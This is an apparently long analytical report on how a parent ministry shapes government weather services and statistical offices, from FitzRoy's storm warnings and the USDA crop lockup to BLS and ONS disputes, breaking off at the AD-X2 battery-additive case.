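The first public bulletin, on March 17, 1952, missed two tornadoes that struck north Texas, outside the area it named. The second, four days later, covered much of an outbreak that killed 204 people. In 1953 the unit inaccurately forecast tornadoes that killed 320 people in Texas, Mississippi and Massachusetts. The Bureau kept forecasting tornadoes, put more effort into research, and had a striking success in Wisconsin and Michigan in 1956.

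The Palm Sunday tornadoes of 1965 killed 266 people even though the Bureau had generally forecast them well. Its survey team found that the public did not know the Bureau could forecast tornadoes and did not understand the danger. This is not very surprising, since the government had refused to print the word "tornado" for half a century. The Bureau started a public education programme and replaced the term "tornado forecast" with "tornado watch".

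### One layer further down

Since 1940 the reorganisations have taken place inside Commerce. In 1965 the department combined the Weather Bureau with the Coast and Geodetic Survey, which mapped the country's shores, in a new Environmental Science Services Administration (ESSA). In 1970 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) replaced ESSA, and the Bureau became the National Weather Service. There was a good scientific case for combining weather and ocean work, but the changes also put another layer of managers between the forecasters and the Secretary. In 2019 that layer, NOAA's leadership, publicly disowned a local weather office's statement about Hurricane Dorian.

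In the first half of 2025, the weather service lost more than 500 employees, over a tenth of its workforce, as the administration dismissed recent hires and encouraged others to resign or retire early. Some local offices could no longer cover the night shift, and several stations launched fewer weather balloons, whose readings feed the forecast models. That summer the government allowed the service to hire about 450 people. The administration's budget request for 2026 kept the service inside NOAA but proposed closing NOAA's research office, which develops many of the tools forecasters use.

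These cuts were part of a drive to shrink the whole federal workforce, so moving the service back to Agriculture would probably not have spared it. A parent department can argue for an exemption, and it has more reason to argue hard if its own clients would miss the forecasts. Its ability to protect the service still depends on its standing with the White House.

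## The British Met Office under trade, science, defence and business ministries

Britain's Met Office has changed parent departments more often than the American weather service. It began in 1854 as a department of the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce and shipping. Scientists later ran the office for several decades, and one of their first decisions was to stop its storm warnings. The Met Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2005/6* dates its move to the Air Ministry to 1920 and to the Ministry of Defence to 1964. It moved to the business department in 2011 and to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023, which the government abolished in July 2026.

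### FitzRoy goes beyond his instructions

The Board of Trade wanted safer and faster voyages. Matthew Maury of the US Navy had used old logbooks to chart winds and currents, and captains who followed his charts saved weeks on long passages. In 1853 the main seafaring nations met in Brussels and agreed that their ships should record the weather in a common form. Britain set up a small office to collect these records under Robert FitzRoy, a naval officer who had commanded HMS *Beagle* on Charles Darwin's voyage. FitzRoy was asked to lend instruments to captains, gather their readings and turn them into statistics, but not to make forecasts.

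In October 1859 a storm drove the ship *Royal Charter* onto the rocks of Anglesey, in Wales, and about 450 people died. FitzRoy studied the storm and concluded that the telegraph could have carried news of it to ports before it arrived. The Board of Trade let him collect daily reports by telegraph from coastal stations. From February 1861 he used them to send storm warnings to harbours, where men hoisted cones and drums on a mast to signal ships.

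That August FitzRoy also began supplying newspapers with general forecasts for the next day or two. The Board had approved the warnings, but the forecasts were largely his own idea. They cost little extra because the telegrams were already arriving. He called them "forecasts" so that readers wouldn't take them for prophecies.

Storm warnings went to skippers who had to decide whether to sail and who knew from experience that weather signs sometimes fail. Newspaper forecasts also reached people with little at stake, and the papers that printed them made fun of the misses. FitzRoy had no instruction from the Board to point to when critics asked why a statistical office was forecasting at all. He died by suicide in April 1865.

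### The Royal Society stops the warnings

The Board of Trade asked the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, for advice on the office's future. A committee of three reported in 1866. Its chairman was Francis Galton, a scientist who had made some of the first weather maps, and the other members came from the Board of Trade and the Admiralty. They found that FitzRoy had neglected the ocean statistics he was hired to collect. They also found no sound scientific basis for the daily forecasts and wanted them stopped. They did not recommend ending the storm warnings, which had been right often enough for sailors to value them.

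One of the committee's complaints was that FitzRoy had never set out his forecasting rules clearly. This was fair, because without clear rules nobody else could test his method and a successor couldn't repeat it.

The government then handed the office to a new committee, chosen by the Royal Society, with a grant of about £10,000 a year. In December 1866 the committee suspended the storm warnings as well as the forecasts. Edward Sabine, the Society's president, objected that the warnings rested on rules of thumb, which the Society could not endorse. The committee put its effort into seven observatories with self-recording instruments, hoping that their observations would eventually lead to a proper theory of the weather.

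The warning threshold, C/(C + L), helps explain how honest people could reach this decision. A skipper might drown in a missed storm but would lose only a day at sea to a false alarm, so he would want a warning even when a storm was unlikely. A false alarm under the Royal Society's name would embarrass it, but a storm that arrived unannounced hardly counted against it, because an office that issues no warnings has not promised any. If a miss harms the forecaster a tenth as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91%. If a miss does the forecaster no harm, the threshold is 100%, and the forecaster's best policy is never to warn.

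FitzRoy's rules of thumb were worth having because skippers would otherwise have had no warning at all. The scientists had reason to object, since meteorology did need better observations and a needless warning could deprive a fishing family of a day's catch. But they were comparing the warnings with what a finished science might one day offer.

Ports and members of Parliament protested, and the Board of Trade took their side. Within about a year the committee brought the warnings back in a more cautious form. It telegraphed harbours when a storm was already under way elsewhere, and a drum was hoisted on a mast to warn sailors, without predicting the wind's direction. The office did not publish daily forecasts again until the late 1870s. In 1875 Galton published a weather map in *The Times*, but it showed the previous day's weather.

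This is a clear example of a scientific parent body protecting its reputation by forecasting less. It is only one case, though, and FitzRoy's death makes it harder to interpret, because the office had lost the one person who knew how to make the forecasts. A purely commercial parent might also have paused them, but the Board of Trade's behaviour afterwards suggests its pause would have been shorter. Members of the Royal Society answered mostly to one another, whereas the Board answered to shipowners and sailors, who noticed every missing warning.

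### Pilots come first

When the First World War began in 1914, each of the armed forces got its own meteorological branch. After the war the government brought most of this work together in the Air Ministry, which ran the Royal Air Force and oversaw civil flying. Pilots needed fresh reports several times a day on cloud height, visibility at the landing ground and wind at several thousand feet, so the ministry paid for forecasters at airfields and for observations of the upper air. As with the American bureau's aviation work, measurements taken for pilots also improved forecasts for the public.

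Belonging to a military department could drive staff away from the office. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker and pacifist, was working out how to calculate the weather from the equations of physics. He resigned when the office joined the Air Ministry. The machines his method needed were decades away, so his departure probably didn't delay better forecasts by much, but the office lost one of the most original scientists it ever employed.

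Public forecasting grew under the Air Ministry in peacetime. The BBC broadcast its first radio weather bulletin on November 14, 1922, according to The Independent, two years after the transfer. The Met Office supplied the bulletins, and in 1954 one of its forecasters, George Cowling, presented the first live television forecast.

In wartime the military's priority was undisputed. The government stopped public forecasts from the outbreak of war in 1939 until 1945, because a forecast for London would also have helped German bomber crews. The office grew from under a thousand people to several thousand, nearly all of them working for the war. Its best-known forecast was for one person, General Eisenhower. In June 1944 James Stagg of the Met Office, who led a team of British and American forecasters, advised him to put off the Normandy landings by a day. Like the general at Tinker Air Force Base,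 Eisenhower could question the forecasters directly and knew the consequences of a mistake in either direction.

A civilian ministry would presumably have imposed the same silence in 1939, since the order served the whole government's war policy. The parent department's influence is easier to see in where the office posted its staff in peacetime, because a forecaster stationed at a bomber base was not available to a fishing port. But the office's largest investment in this period was in computers, which served all its users. It began routine computer forecasts in 1965, a year after the Ministry of Defence absorbed the Air Ministry, and the same calculation could guide both an air force squadron and a television presenter.

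The Met Office's worst public failure under the Ministry of Defence came in October 1987, when a violent storm killed 18 people in Britain. Forecasters had expected severe weather several days ahead, but by the eve of the storm their public forecasts stressed rain more than wind. They had few observations from the sea area where the storm developed, and little connects the error to the ministry. The following year, still under the ministry, the office set up a national severe weather warning service for the public. Defence control therefore did not prevent a major expansion of civilian warnings once the public and press demanded one.

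### A business inside a ministry

In 1990 the Met Office became an executive agency, which is part of a department but has its own chief executive and targets. In 1996 it became a trading fund, which covers its costs by selling services rather than relying on an annual grant. Under this arrangement, even government departments are customers that sign agreements and pay for the services they receive.

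The change made it easy to move the office between departments. *The Transfer of Functions Order 2011* made the Secretary of State for Business, Innovation and Skills the trading fund's source of loans in place of the Defence Secretary. The Ministry of Defence stopped being the parent but remained a major client. Under its framework document with DSIT (Met Office, 2025), the office still gives the armed forces "operational, strategic and intelligence support" and also serves allied forces.

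Most of the Met Office's money comes from the public sector, although its status as a trading fund in a business department could suggest that it might put paying customers ahead of the public. The framework document lists the largest sources as the Public Weather Service, the climate research programme and agreements with the defence, environment and foreign ministries. While it was in the business department, the office described itself as "operating on a commercial basis under set targets", in a profile that the Open Data Institute hosts under the title *Met Office*.

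The Public Weather Service covers free forecasts and severe weather warnings. Its formal customer is a group of public bodies that use the forecasts, with an independent chair and a member who represents the public. The group decides what the service should include and checks whether the Met Office delivers it. The parent department appoints the chief executive, but it shares the power to define the work with this group.

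The purpose of the service barely changed when its parent department did. In an agreement made under the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, the Met Office described a "trustworthy and reliable public forecast for UK citizens at home and abroad". The later *Public Weather Service Customer Supplier Agreement*, signed under DSIT, keeps nearly the same sentence but drops "at home and abroad". The similar wording is weak evidence of continuity, because officials copy such paragraphs from one agreement to the next, and a shift in priorities would show up first in budgets and staffing. But this move apparently came without new instructions, unlike the moves to Agriculture and to the Royal Society.

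The parent department keeps considerable power over the Met Office, which is not a separate legal entity. The Secretary of State appoints the office's chief executive and the chair of its board, and the framework document that sets out how the two sides work together conveys no legal powers. Under the document, the office's climate science should "constructively challenge" policy as well as support it, while a group of departments works to keep the office aligned with the government's priorities. These aims could conflict if a minister disliked a climate projection, and both the minister and the scientists could cite the document in their support.

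Other provisions protect the office's contact with the public. The Cabinet Office lets it keep its own website and channels so it can deliver its services, including warnings, "independently and effectively". Regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act require other emergency bodies to take account of the office's arrangements for warning the public. A department that wanted to hold back a storm warning would therefore have to interfere with a system that police forces and councils rely on.

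### Losing the BBC and getting it back

Commercial pressure could lead a weather service to keep its best information for paying customers, or to make its free forecasts more dramatic to attract an audience. The Met Office has some incentive to do both, because it can license its data commercially and may use its public channels to help fund its services.

The Met Office had supplied forecasts to the BBC for more than 90 years when it lost the contract to a private company, MeteoGroup, in 2016. According to ForecastWatch, a company that rates weather forecasts, the BBC had to open the contract to competition because it had a legal duty to get the best value for licence fee payers. The Met Office stopped supplying the BBC in February 2018. An American firm, DTN, later bought MeteoGroup.

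In a blog post about losing its BBC contract, the Met Office (2018) told the public that the official severe weather warnings would "continue to be seen and heard on the BBC." It also promised to keep supplying forecasts through television, radio, websites, apps and newspapers. The Public Weather Service paid for the warnings, so losing the contract gave the office no financial reason to withhold them from the BBC.

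The Met Office lost its place in front of the BBC's audience. Matt Brittin, the BBC's director-general, calls BBC Weather the country's biggest weather provider. For more than eight years, its viewers saw forecasts from one organisation and official warnings from another. If the two disagreed about how bad a storm would be, viewers had no simple way to decide between them. This was a disadvantage to the public even if both forecasts were good. It resulted from a rule about the BBC's spending, regardless of which department the Met Office belonged to.

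The BBC and the Met Office announced their reunion in July 2025 (NewscastStudio, *BBC and Met Office announce partnership to enhance weather coverage*, 2025). DTN would keep supplying the forecasts for the time being (BBC News, *BBC reunites with Met Office for weather forecasts*). The new service started on November 26, 2026. It includes a ten-day hourly forecast, more local reports and a BBC Weather Centre at the Met Office's headquarters in Exeter (Linden, *BBC and Met Office launch new weather partnership*, 2026). Users of the BBC's weather app can also choose to receive the official warnings, and the Met Office's name appears on the weather reports.

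The branding matters for credibility because readers can learn a source's slant only if they know whose forecast they are reading. With its name on the BBC's reports, the Met Office will get more of the credit for good forecasts and the blame for bad ones. It is much too early to say whether trust in either organisation has changed.

There is less evidence on whether the Met Office exaggerated its warnings to attract an audience. In the Devon rainfall exercise, its first-guess tool produced few red warnings. The office was then a trading fund in the business department, so this is weak evidence that it was not exaggerating. A better test would compare the office's stated probabilities with the observed weather before and after 1996, separately for free and paid forecasts. The BBC episode shows that commercial competition changed whose forecasts the BBC carried, but there is no sign that it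 changed the warnings.

### Who owns the Met Office after DSIT?

DSIT was a short-lived parent department. According to DSIT (2025), the then prime minister created it on February 7, 2023, from parts of two older departments. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke it up and, in the same reorganisation, moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office.

The Met Office's most likely new parent is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the renamed business ministry. The government's main announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), gives science to that department but does not mention the Met Office. Times Higher Education's *McDonald seen as likely science minister amid reshuffle confusion* reports that the science minister was also to move there. This suggests the Met Office may move too, because under the 2025 framework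 the chair of the Public Weather Service's customer group answers to the science minister, and the Secretary of State may give that minister other powers over the office.

Parliament had trouble getting a full list of where DSIT's responsibilities had gone. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers in August to ask where the department's teams were going. On September 10 the government told the committee that it had still not settled where a small number of policy areas and corporate functions would go. The government expected to finish the arrangements by the end of the month, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

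If the business department is now responsible for the Met Office, the office has returned to the kind of ministry that founded it, since the business secretary is by custom also President of the Board of Trade. The uncertainty does not seem to have disrupted the office's public work, and it launched the BBC service four months after the announcement. A trading fund with signed agreements and several large customers can probably withstand a few months of uncertainty about its parent department more easily than an agency funded by a single department's grant.

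### Where other countries put their forecasters

Governments place their weather services under different ministries. Italy's main state service is part of the air force, under the defence ministry. Germany's is under the transport ministry, and Japan's is under a ministry for land, infrastructure and transport. Brazil's national meteorological institute is in the agriculture ministry, as the American service was until 1940. India's is under a ministry of earth sciences, and China's weather administration reports directly to the State Council, the country's cabinet.

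The choice of parent department often reflects who needed forecasts most when the government last reorganised, and it is a weaker guide to the service's present work than one might expect. Treaties fix part of every service's mandate. The convention on safety at sea obliges governments to provide forecasts and warnings for shipping, and the convention on civil aviation requires them to designate an authority for weather services to airliners. Italy has the same duties as Britain, although its forecasters are military personnel.

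Ranking ministries by the accuracy of their forecasters would not work well either. National services depend on one another's observations, and many European ones, including Italy's and Britain's, support the same forecasting centre and satellite organisation, so a small service in a badly run ministry can start from an excellent global forecast. A rich country can also afford more radars and faster computers, whichever ministry runs the agency.

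Countries sometimes decide that military control of forecasting no longer suits them. Argentina took its weather service out of the air force in the 2000s but kept it under the defence ministry, with civilians in charge. Italy has created a civilian agency, ItaliaMeteo, to coordinate national and regional forecasting, but has kept the air force's service.

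## Statistical offices inside departments that serve farmers, workers and business

A crop estimate can cost people money even when it is correct. If the US Department of Agriculture announces a bigger cotton harvest than traders expected, the price usually falls, so mills buy more cheaply and growers, who are among the department's main clients, earn less. The Department of Labor has a similar difficulty when it measures consumer prices, because employers and unions use the result to argue over pay.

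### The cotton leak and the locked room

In the early 1900s, three officials of the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Statistics set the national cotton estimates. They compared reports from up to six sources, including county correspondents, cotton ginners and bankers, and agreed on the figures shortly before the noon release. One of the three, Edwin Holmes, had a partner in New York, the cotton trader Louis Van Riper. According to *Safeguarding America's Agricultural Statistics* (Allen 2007), Holmes would go out and tell Van Riper the figure as soon as the three had settled it.

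Rumours of insider trading spread in 1904. The bureau's chief, John Hyde, did not believe them, but ordered the three to stay in the work area until each report was out. Holmes then began signalling with a window blind. He and Van Riper guessed a likely figure in advance. A blind halfway up the window meant that the real figure was close to their guess, and other positions meant that it was higher or lower.

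The scheme collapsed because the estimate changed after Holmes had set the blind on June 2, 1905. A colleague asked for another look and the three revised the figure, but Van Riper had already traded on the old one. He complained by telegram that the published report was fraudulent, which revealed that he had known an earlier version. Secretary of Agriculture James Wilson called Holmes a "scoundrel" in *Letter from James Wilson to Theodore Roosevelt* (1905). No law yet banned insider trading on crop figures, and prosecutors took several years to get a $5,000 fine. Hyde, whom Allen considers honourable, resigned.

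Wilson's assistant secretary, Willet Hays, replaced the fixed panel with a crop reporting board. He chose eight qualified people, half in Washington and half agents in the states, and four sat for each major report. The state agents had seen the crops themselves, and a trader could no longer be sure whom to bribe. In August the board corrected the June cotton figure. It also corrected a tobacco estimate in which the staff had missed three arithmetic errors during the upheaval.

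The release procedure was designed to stop anyone who knew the national figure from disclosing it early. State agents mailed their recommendations in specially marked envelopes or telegraphed them in cipher. Officials kept the envelopes in a mailbox with two locks that needed two sets of keys. On release day they locked the work area before opening the mailbox, then drew the curtains and compared the sources. By 1907 each board member reviewed the evidence alone before the members compared recommendations. At the appointed time, the staff gave the report to everyone waiting and to two telegraph companies.

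The present version, called the lockup, follows the same order. State offices send encrypted estimates, and NASS, the National Agricultural Statistics Service, decrypts them only after it has locked and alarmed the doors, covered the windows and put an officer at the single entrance. Staff also disconnect the telephones and check for listening devices. Each state office sees only its own data, so nobody can calculate the national forecast for crops such as corn and soybeans before the lockup begins. The Secretary of Agriculture comes in just before the release, hears a briefing and signs the report. Other departments give the White House's Council of Economic Advisers an early look at major economic figures. According to Allen, NASS lets the council's members come into the lockup, but they may not leave or call anyone until the release.

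Until 2018 reporters could read the reports about 90 minutes early, though they could not publish before noon. USDA (2018) announced new procedures to give everyone access at the same time. The lockup was still in use in August 2024, and its visitors were still hearing the story of the window blind, according to AgriNews' *Indiana farmer guest of USDA report lockup* (2024).

Congress passed three laws on crop reporting in March 1909. One punishes officials who leak crop information, another punishes those who knowingly issue false crop figures, and the third requires the Secretary to approve the monthly crop report before publication. But NASS's *Security Pledge* states that its reports need no departmental approval and that the final decision belongs to the board, which has no political appointees. The conflict is smaller in practice because the Secretary has only a few minutes to object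 to a number, in a locked room with many statisticians and often some visiting farmers.

The lockup cannot protect decisions made months earlier, such as what to count and who sits on the board. Cotton growers' allies in Congress changed both by law. A 1912 law required the July report to show cotton acres still in cultivation, although other crops were reported by acres planted. Allen takes this as a sign that the industry worried an official report might overstate the crop. A 1924 law required that at least three members of the board for cotton production reports be field statisticians from the cotton states, and that most of the board know how cotton was grown. These requirements made some sense when news travelled slowly, but they stayed in force until 1996. Allen records no matching seats for people who knew the cotton mills, which gained when prices fell.

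### The ban on cotton price forecasts

In September 1927 the department's Bureau of Agricultural Economics ended a cotton report with a forecast. If the crop estimate held and prices responded to supply as they had before, "it is likely that prices will decline the next few months." *Time* reported a near-panic on the cotton exchanges. Prices did fall, and Congress concluded that the forecast had caused the fall (Townsend 1987, *This Was a High-Powered Instrument That Sent its Projectile to the Vitals*).

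Congress may have been partly right, since traders had reason to think the department knew more than they did. But the statement repeated one from the previous month's report and rested on a crop estimate that traders could interpret themselves, so prices might well have fallen anyway.

A law of June 15, 1929, banned officials from predicting cotton prices in government publications. The penalty was a fine of $500 to $5,000 or up to five years in prison. The ban, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, exempted members of the farm board that the same act created. It covered only cotton, although a bill that a House committee considered in January 1928 would have covered wheat and other crops too (U.S. Congress, *Prohibit crop price predictions by Government officials or employees*, 1928).

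The ban lasted until the farm bill of May 2008. While it was in force, a committee in the department still calculated cotton prices every month but kept the results to itself, according to *U.S. Cotton Prices and the World Cotton Market*, from USDA's Economic Research Service. Townsend compared the unpublished forecasts made since 1964 with the futures market and found them about equally accurate. Publishing them would have given traders little new information, so the ban probably did the market little harm, but it made the department's forecasts harder for outsiders to verify. By the time the ban ended, the department had noticed systematic errors in its cotton price models, although other agencies had found the same in theirs.

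After an official used the crop estimates to commit fraud in 1905, Congress kept the estimates and added penalties to protect them. But when officials made an honest forecast of lower prices in 1927 and it came true, Congress threatened their successors with prison. Growers needed public crop estimates because large traders could pay for private ones. Pietruska's *Forecasting Risk and the Risk of Forecasting in the American Cotton Market* notes that the department had presented its crop reports since 1863 as a way to steady the markets, while people accused private forecasters of unsettling them. An official prediction of lower prices was much less useful to growers, and it seemed to take money from them directly.

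A crop estimate is also easier to defend than a price forecast, because within months anyone can compare it with the number of bales ginned. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the department was publishing price forecasts for 24 other commodities by the time the cotton ban ended. Cotton had unusual political weight in the 1920s. Congress, not the department, took away the forecasters' mandate, which shows that an agency's clients can bypass its parent department and appeal to legislators.

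### How the labour statisticians came to the Department of Labor

American unions campaigned for almost twenty years for a federal office to collect facts about workers. In 1884 Congress created a Bureau of Labor, but put it in the Department of the Interior. According to *Origins*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own history, Terence Powderly of the Knights of Labor, a powerful union, applied to run it and brought President Arthur more than 1,500 petitions supporting him. A report to Arthur described Carroll Wright, who ran a similar bureau in Massachusetts, as "Not a labor man. Excellent statistician," and Arthur eventually chose him.

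Wright relied on voluntary answers, so he needed employers and unions to trust him. He sent trained agents to collect the facts in person and kept the names of firms secret. In 1898 he promised a San Francisco businessman that not even a senator would get those names. When some unions held back, Samuel Gompers of the American Federation of Labor (AFL) urged them to cooperate.

Congress made the Bureau of Labor an independent Department of Labor in 1888, without a seat in the cabinet. In 1903 it became a bureau again, in a new Department of Commerce and Labor, with about 100 of the department's 9,210 employees. Manufacturers had wanted a commerce department to help them sell abroad, but most unions objected to sharing it. Andrew Furuseth of the Seamen's Union said the value of the old office lay in "the absolute reliability of the information it furnishes" and doubted that this reliability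 could survive the merger. Senator Marcus Hanna replied that the interests of labour and capital were identical.

Within eighteen months, Furuseth seemed to have been right. In July 1904 the bureau reported that hourly wages in 1903 were 16.3% above their 1890s average and food prices were 10.3% above theirs, so an hour's pay bought 5.4% more food (1.163/1.103 = 1.054). It was an election year, and the butchers' union journal accused Wright of editing the figures for political purposes. The mineworkers' journal made a better argument, that an hourly wage means little without the number of days worked.

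But the unions had also judged the office by its results before the merger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Carroll Wright* describes a union periodical that complained in 1895 that the office's strike statistics counted what workers lost and left out what they gained. The same periodical welcomed the office's 1901 report, also issued under Wright, which showed that only 36% of strikes had failed. After the merger, critics could blame the new parent department for a figure they disliked, but they might well have disliked it anyway.

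In 1913 Congress created a cabinet-level Department of Labor and put the Bureau of Labor Statistics in it (Weinberg 1984, *BLS and the economy*). The current proposal to move the bureau to the Department of Commerce would restore part of the arrangement that Furuseth opposed.

### The wartime quarrel over the cost of living

Unions disputed the bureau's cost-of-living index during the Second World War, even though the bureau belonged to the department that served workers. The government used the index partly to justify holding general wage increases to 15% above January 1941 levels. The index had risen 24% by June 1943, but unions argued that living costs had actually risen far more, because the quality of goods had fallen and the cheapest lines were no longer sold.

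Any pressure to keep the index low came from outside the Labor Department. William Davis, who chaired the National War Labor Board, wrote to the bureau that wage policy assumed stable living costs and that the board "must be in a position to prove" it with an official index. In the same letter, he said he wanted the index to show price changes faithfully.

Secretary of Labor Frances Perkins asked the American Statistical Association to review the index. Its committee, under Frederick Mills of Columbia University, reported in October 1943 that the index was trustworthy as a measure of prices but that people were using it for purposes it was not suited to. Union representatives then estimated that the cost of living had risen at least 43.5% between January 1941 and December 1943, compared with the bureau's figure of 23.5%.

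Prices had risen 23.5% by the bureau's figures and 43.5% by the unions'. A worker whose pay had gone up by the permitted 15% could therefore buy 7% less than before on the bureau's figures (1.15/1.235 = 0.93), but 20% less on the unions' (1.15/1.435 = 0.80). In June 1944 George Meany of the AFL told the bureau's annual conference with union researchers that the bureau had "obsequiously acquiesced" in a policy of holding down the index to hold down wages.

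A second committee, under the economist Wesley Mitchell, soon found that the bureau had done a competent job and had understated price rises by only three or four percentage points, mainly because it missed declines in quality. The unions were right that the bureau's figure was too low, but this error explained no more than a fifth of the 20-point gap. After the committee's correction, the worker with a 15% pay rise could buy about 9 or 10% less than in January 1941.

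The reviewers were not fully independent. Mitchell had led the wartime price section where Isador Lubin, the bureau's commissioner, worked in 1918, and the other two committee members worked for federal agencies. But they reported an error in the bureau's figures, a finding that partly supported the unions, so they are less likely to have been covering for the bureau.

The reviews did more to settle how far prices had risen than to end the dispute. Davis added half a point for small cities and put the total rise to September 1944 at about 30%, against an official 25.5%, but the government kept its wage limit until the war ended. The unions continued to dissent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Isador Lubin*, Perkins ended the annual conferences after Meany's speech and resisted the Mitchell committee's advice to rename the index. Her successor agreed in July 1945 to the more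 modest name of consumers' price index. A new commissioner, Ewan Clague, later set up formal advisory committees for unions and for business. These gave both sides a regular place to raise complaints, but they could not have stopped presidents from attacking the bureau in 1971 and 2025.

### Britain moves its statisticians towards the Treasury

Britain had left most statistics to the departments that used them. In January 1941 Winston Churchill had a small Central Statistical Office set up in the War Cabinet Office to coordinate the government's figures for the war effort. The office stayed at the centre of government after the war, but departments still collected most of the statistics. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher ordered a review by Derek Rayner, who concluded that statisticians should set their priorities according to the needs of the government of the day. The government then cut its statistical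 service by about a quarter, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Chronology of Key Dates and Events*.

By 1988 the main doubt was about the quality of the statistics. National income can be measured by adding up incomes, spending or output, and in principle the three totals are equal. If separate departments collect the data from different lists of firms, the totals diverge and nobody is responsible for finding out why. After a parliamentary committee considered the 1988 Budget, Stephen Pickford led a Cabinet Office review that recommended bringing economic statistics together.

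In a written answer in April 1989, Thatcher announced that the Central Statistical Office would take over business statistics from the trade department and the retail prices index from the employment department (Hansard, 1989). The office grew from fewer than 200 people to more than 1,000 and became responsible to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister. This created a new problem, because voters judge a chancellor by growth and inflation, and an office responsible to the chancellor now measured both. As a safeguard, the head of the office kept direct access to the prime minister on questions of integrity. Business also kept some influence, because the trade secretary would agree targets with the office for limiting the number of forms firms had to fill in.

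*Arrangements for the Release of Statistics by the Central Statistical Office* (Hibbert, 1989) shows that two weeks before the new department opened, its director asked for an early meeting with a Treasury minister about how it would release its figures. The request was ordinary for a head of department, but such contact also makes outsiders suspicious.

In the 1990s the doubts were more about integrity. Britain's best-known unemployment figure counted people claiming benefit, so it fell when ministers tightened the rules for claiming. In 1995 the government abolished the Employment Department, and the Central Statistical Office took over much of its statistical work. In April 1996 the Central Statistical Office merged with the office that ran the census to form the Office for National Statistics (ONS). According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *History of National Statistics* (2020),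 the chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, was trying to strengthen official statistics. But the ONS stayed under the Treasury, although the opposition had already called for a body that reported to Parliament.

The suspicion continued after the merger. In a later paper, the UK government acknowledged that surveys showed public concern about political interference. The 2007 statistics Act moved the ONS out of the Treasury and put it under an independent board, the UK Statistics Authority.

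### What independence did not fix

The worst recent failure of British statistics happened after that change. The ONS's labour force survey, its main source on employment, depends on households agreeing to take part. By 2023 fewer than one in five agreed, and that October the ONS suspended its usual estimates. The Bank of England then had to set interest rates without a reliable unemployment figure.

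In June 2025 Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, reported on the ONS's performance and culture. He traced most of the problems with its core economic figures to the office's own decisions. Its leaders had favoured new projects over routine surveys, planned and budgeted badly, and been reluctant to hear bad news. These problems could arise without pressure from ministers. Falling response rates, which have affected many countries, would have caused the ONS some trouble under any management, but its managers were responsible for deciding how to spend its money.

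The problems had been "in plain sight" for years before Devereux compiled them, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a parliamentary hearing. That is awkward for the Authority because its board oversees both the ONS and the regulator that checks the ONS's work. Members of Parliament asked the Authority's chair, Robert Chote, how involved the board was in decisions by the leaders of the two bodies.

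Giving ministers more control over the figures would not have persuaded more households to answer the survey. The Royal Statistical Society and other bodies therefore had a good case when they wrote to Parliament in September 2025 to warn against "watering down" the ONS's independence in the name of accountability (Markson, 2025, *Concerns raised over PACAC chair's comments on ONS independence*). But somebody outside the office did need the power to ask why response rates were falling and to insist on an answer.

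### Many offices or one

One argument for leaving statisticians in the departments is that they can learn useful things there. The crop board, for example, used agents who had walked the fields. A statistician who works beside the officials running a benefit hears about a rule change before it distorts the count. Departmental statisticians are also more likely to work on questions that somebody needs answered.

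However, a forecaster may not get useful information even when its own department has it. In 1972 Soviet buyers quietly bought a large part of the American grain crop at low prices. Many people in the Agriculture Department knew of some of the purchases, but nobody had the job of combining what they knew. After embarrassing hearings in Congress, the department created a process for pooling its information. In 1977 it added a World Agricultural Outlook Board, which also prepares its forecasts in a lockup. Even then, some users complained in 1984 that the department's crop and outlook reports gave mixed messages. From January 1985 the department released them at the same time.

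A central office can use one list of firms and one set of release rules, and it is further from any single group of clients. Wheat growers have little influence over an office that also counts births and measures inflation. But a central office still has a parent, and a mistake in its management can damage many figures at once. It may also put its customers in government ahead of the rest. The Royal Statistical Society's *Public statistics* (2024) criticised the Cabinet Office for holding that the government's needs, especially for economic statistics, should come first, a view close to Rayner's in 1980.

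Government statistical work is seldom placed wholly inside departments or wholly outside them. When the ONS opened, Times Higher Education's *Single office to run Whitehall statistics* (1996) reported that departments would keep their influence over which figures were gathered and why. The Cabinet Office's *UKSA Review* of 2024 found that the system ranged from the ONS, with more than 5,000 staff, to departmental units of a handful of people. Since 1968, statisticians across the departments have belonged to one Government Statistical Service with a professional head. This gives a statistician in a small unit colleagues outside the department, and possibly a next job that doesn't depend on pleasing the department's minister.

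## Cases in which governments put pressure on forecasters and evaluators

Governments that dislike an official finding seldom falsify it. Of the governments in six well-documented cases since 1953, only Argentina's responded to unwelcome figures by publishing false ones. The others did not change the figures but targeted the person responsible for them, the document that explained them or the event where they were presented. In five of the cases, the agency had an ordinary parent department. The sixth agency, Greece's statistical authority, had just become independent, but its head was still prosecuted.

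### A powder for dead batteries

The National Bureau of Standards, part of the Department of Commerce, maintained the country's units of measurement. It is now NIST, where the US government first set up its AI testing centre. The bureau also tested products for regulators, a sideline that cost about $25,000 in 1952, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*.

One of those products was AD-X2, a powder that a California businessman, Jess Ritchie, sold as a way to revive worn-out car batteries. The Bureau's chemists identified it as a mixture of two common salts. They treated some of a battery's cells with it and left at least one untreated, so that age or rough handling could not explain any difference. They found no benefit, and neither did the Army when it tried the powder on 200 batteries.

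The Bureau normally published results for a class of products without naming brands. But Ritchie kept saying that the Bureau had never tested AD-X2, so in 1950 it let the National Better Business Bureau name the powder in a bulletin. Ritchie's sales rose at first because several magazines sided with the small manufacturer. After the Bureau published its own circular on battery additives, sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of 1951 to $40,000 in the last.

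Ritchie's distributors wrote to their senators, and 28 senators and one congressman then wrote to the Bureau. According to APS News (2024), the Bureau's acting director, Allen Astin, personally supervised another test in May 1952, using a procedure that Ritchie had said would certainly show the powder's merits. The Bureau still found no reason to change its conclusion.

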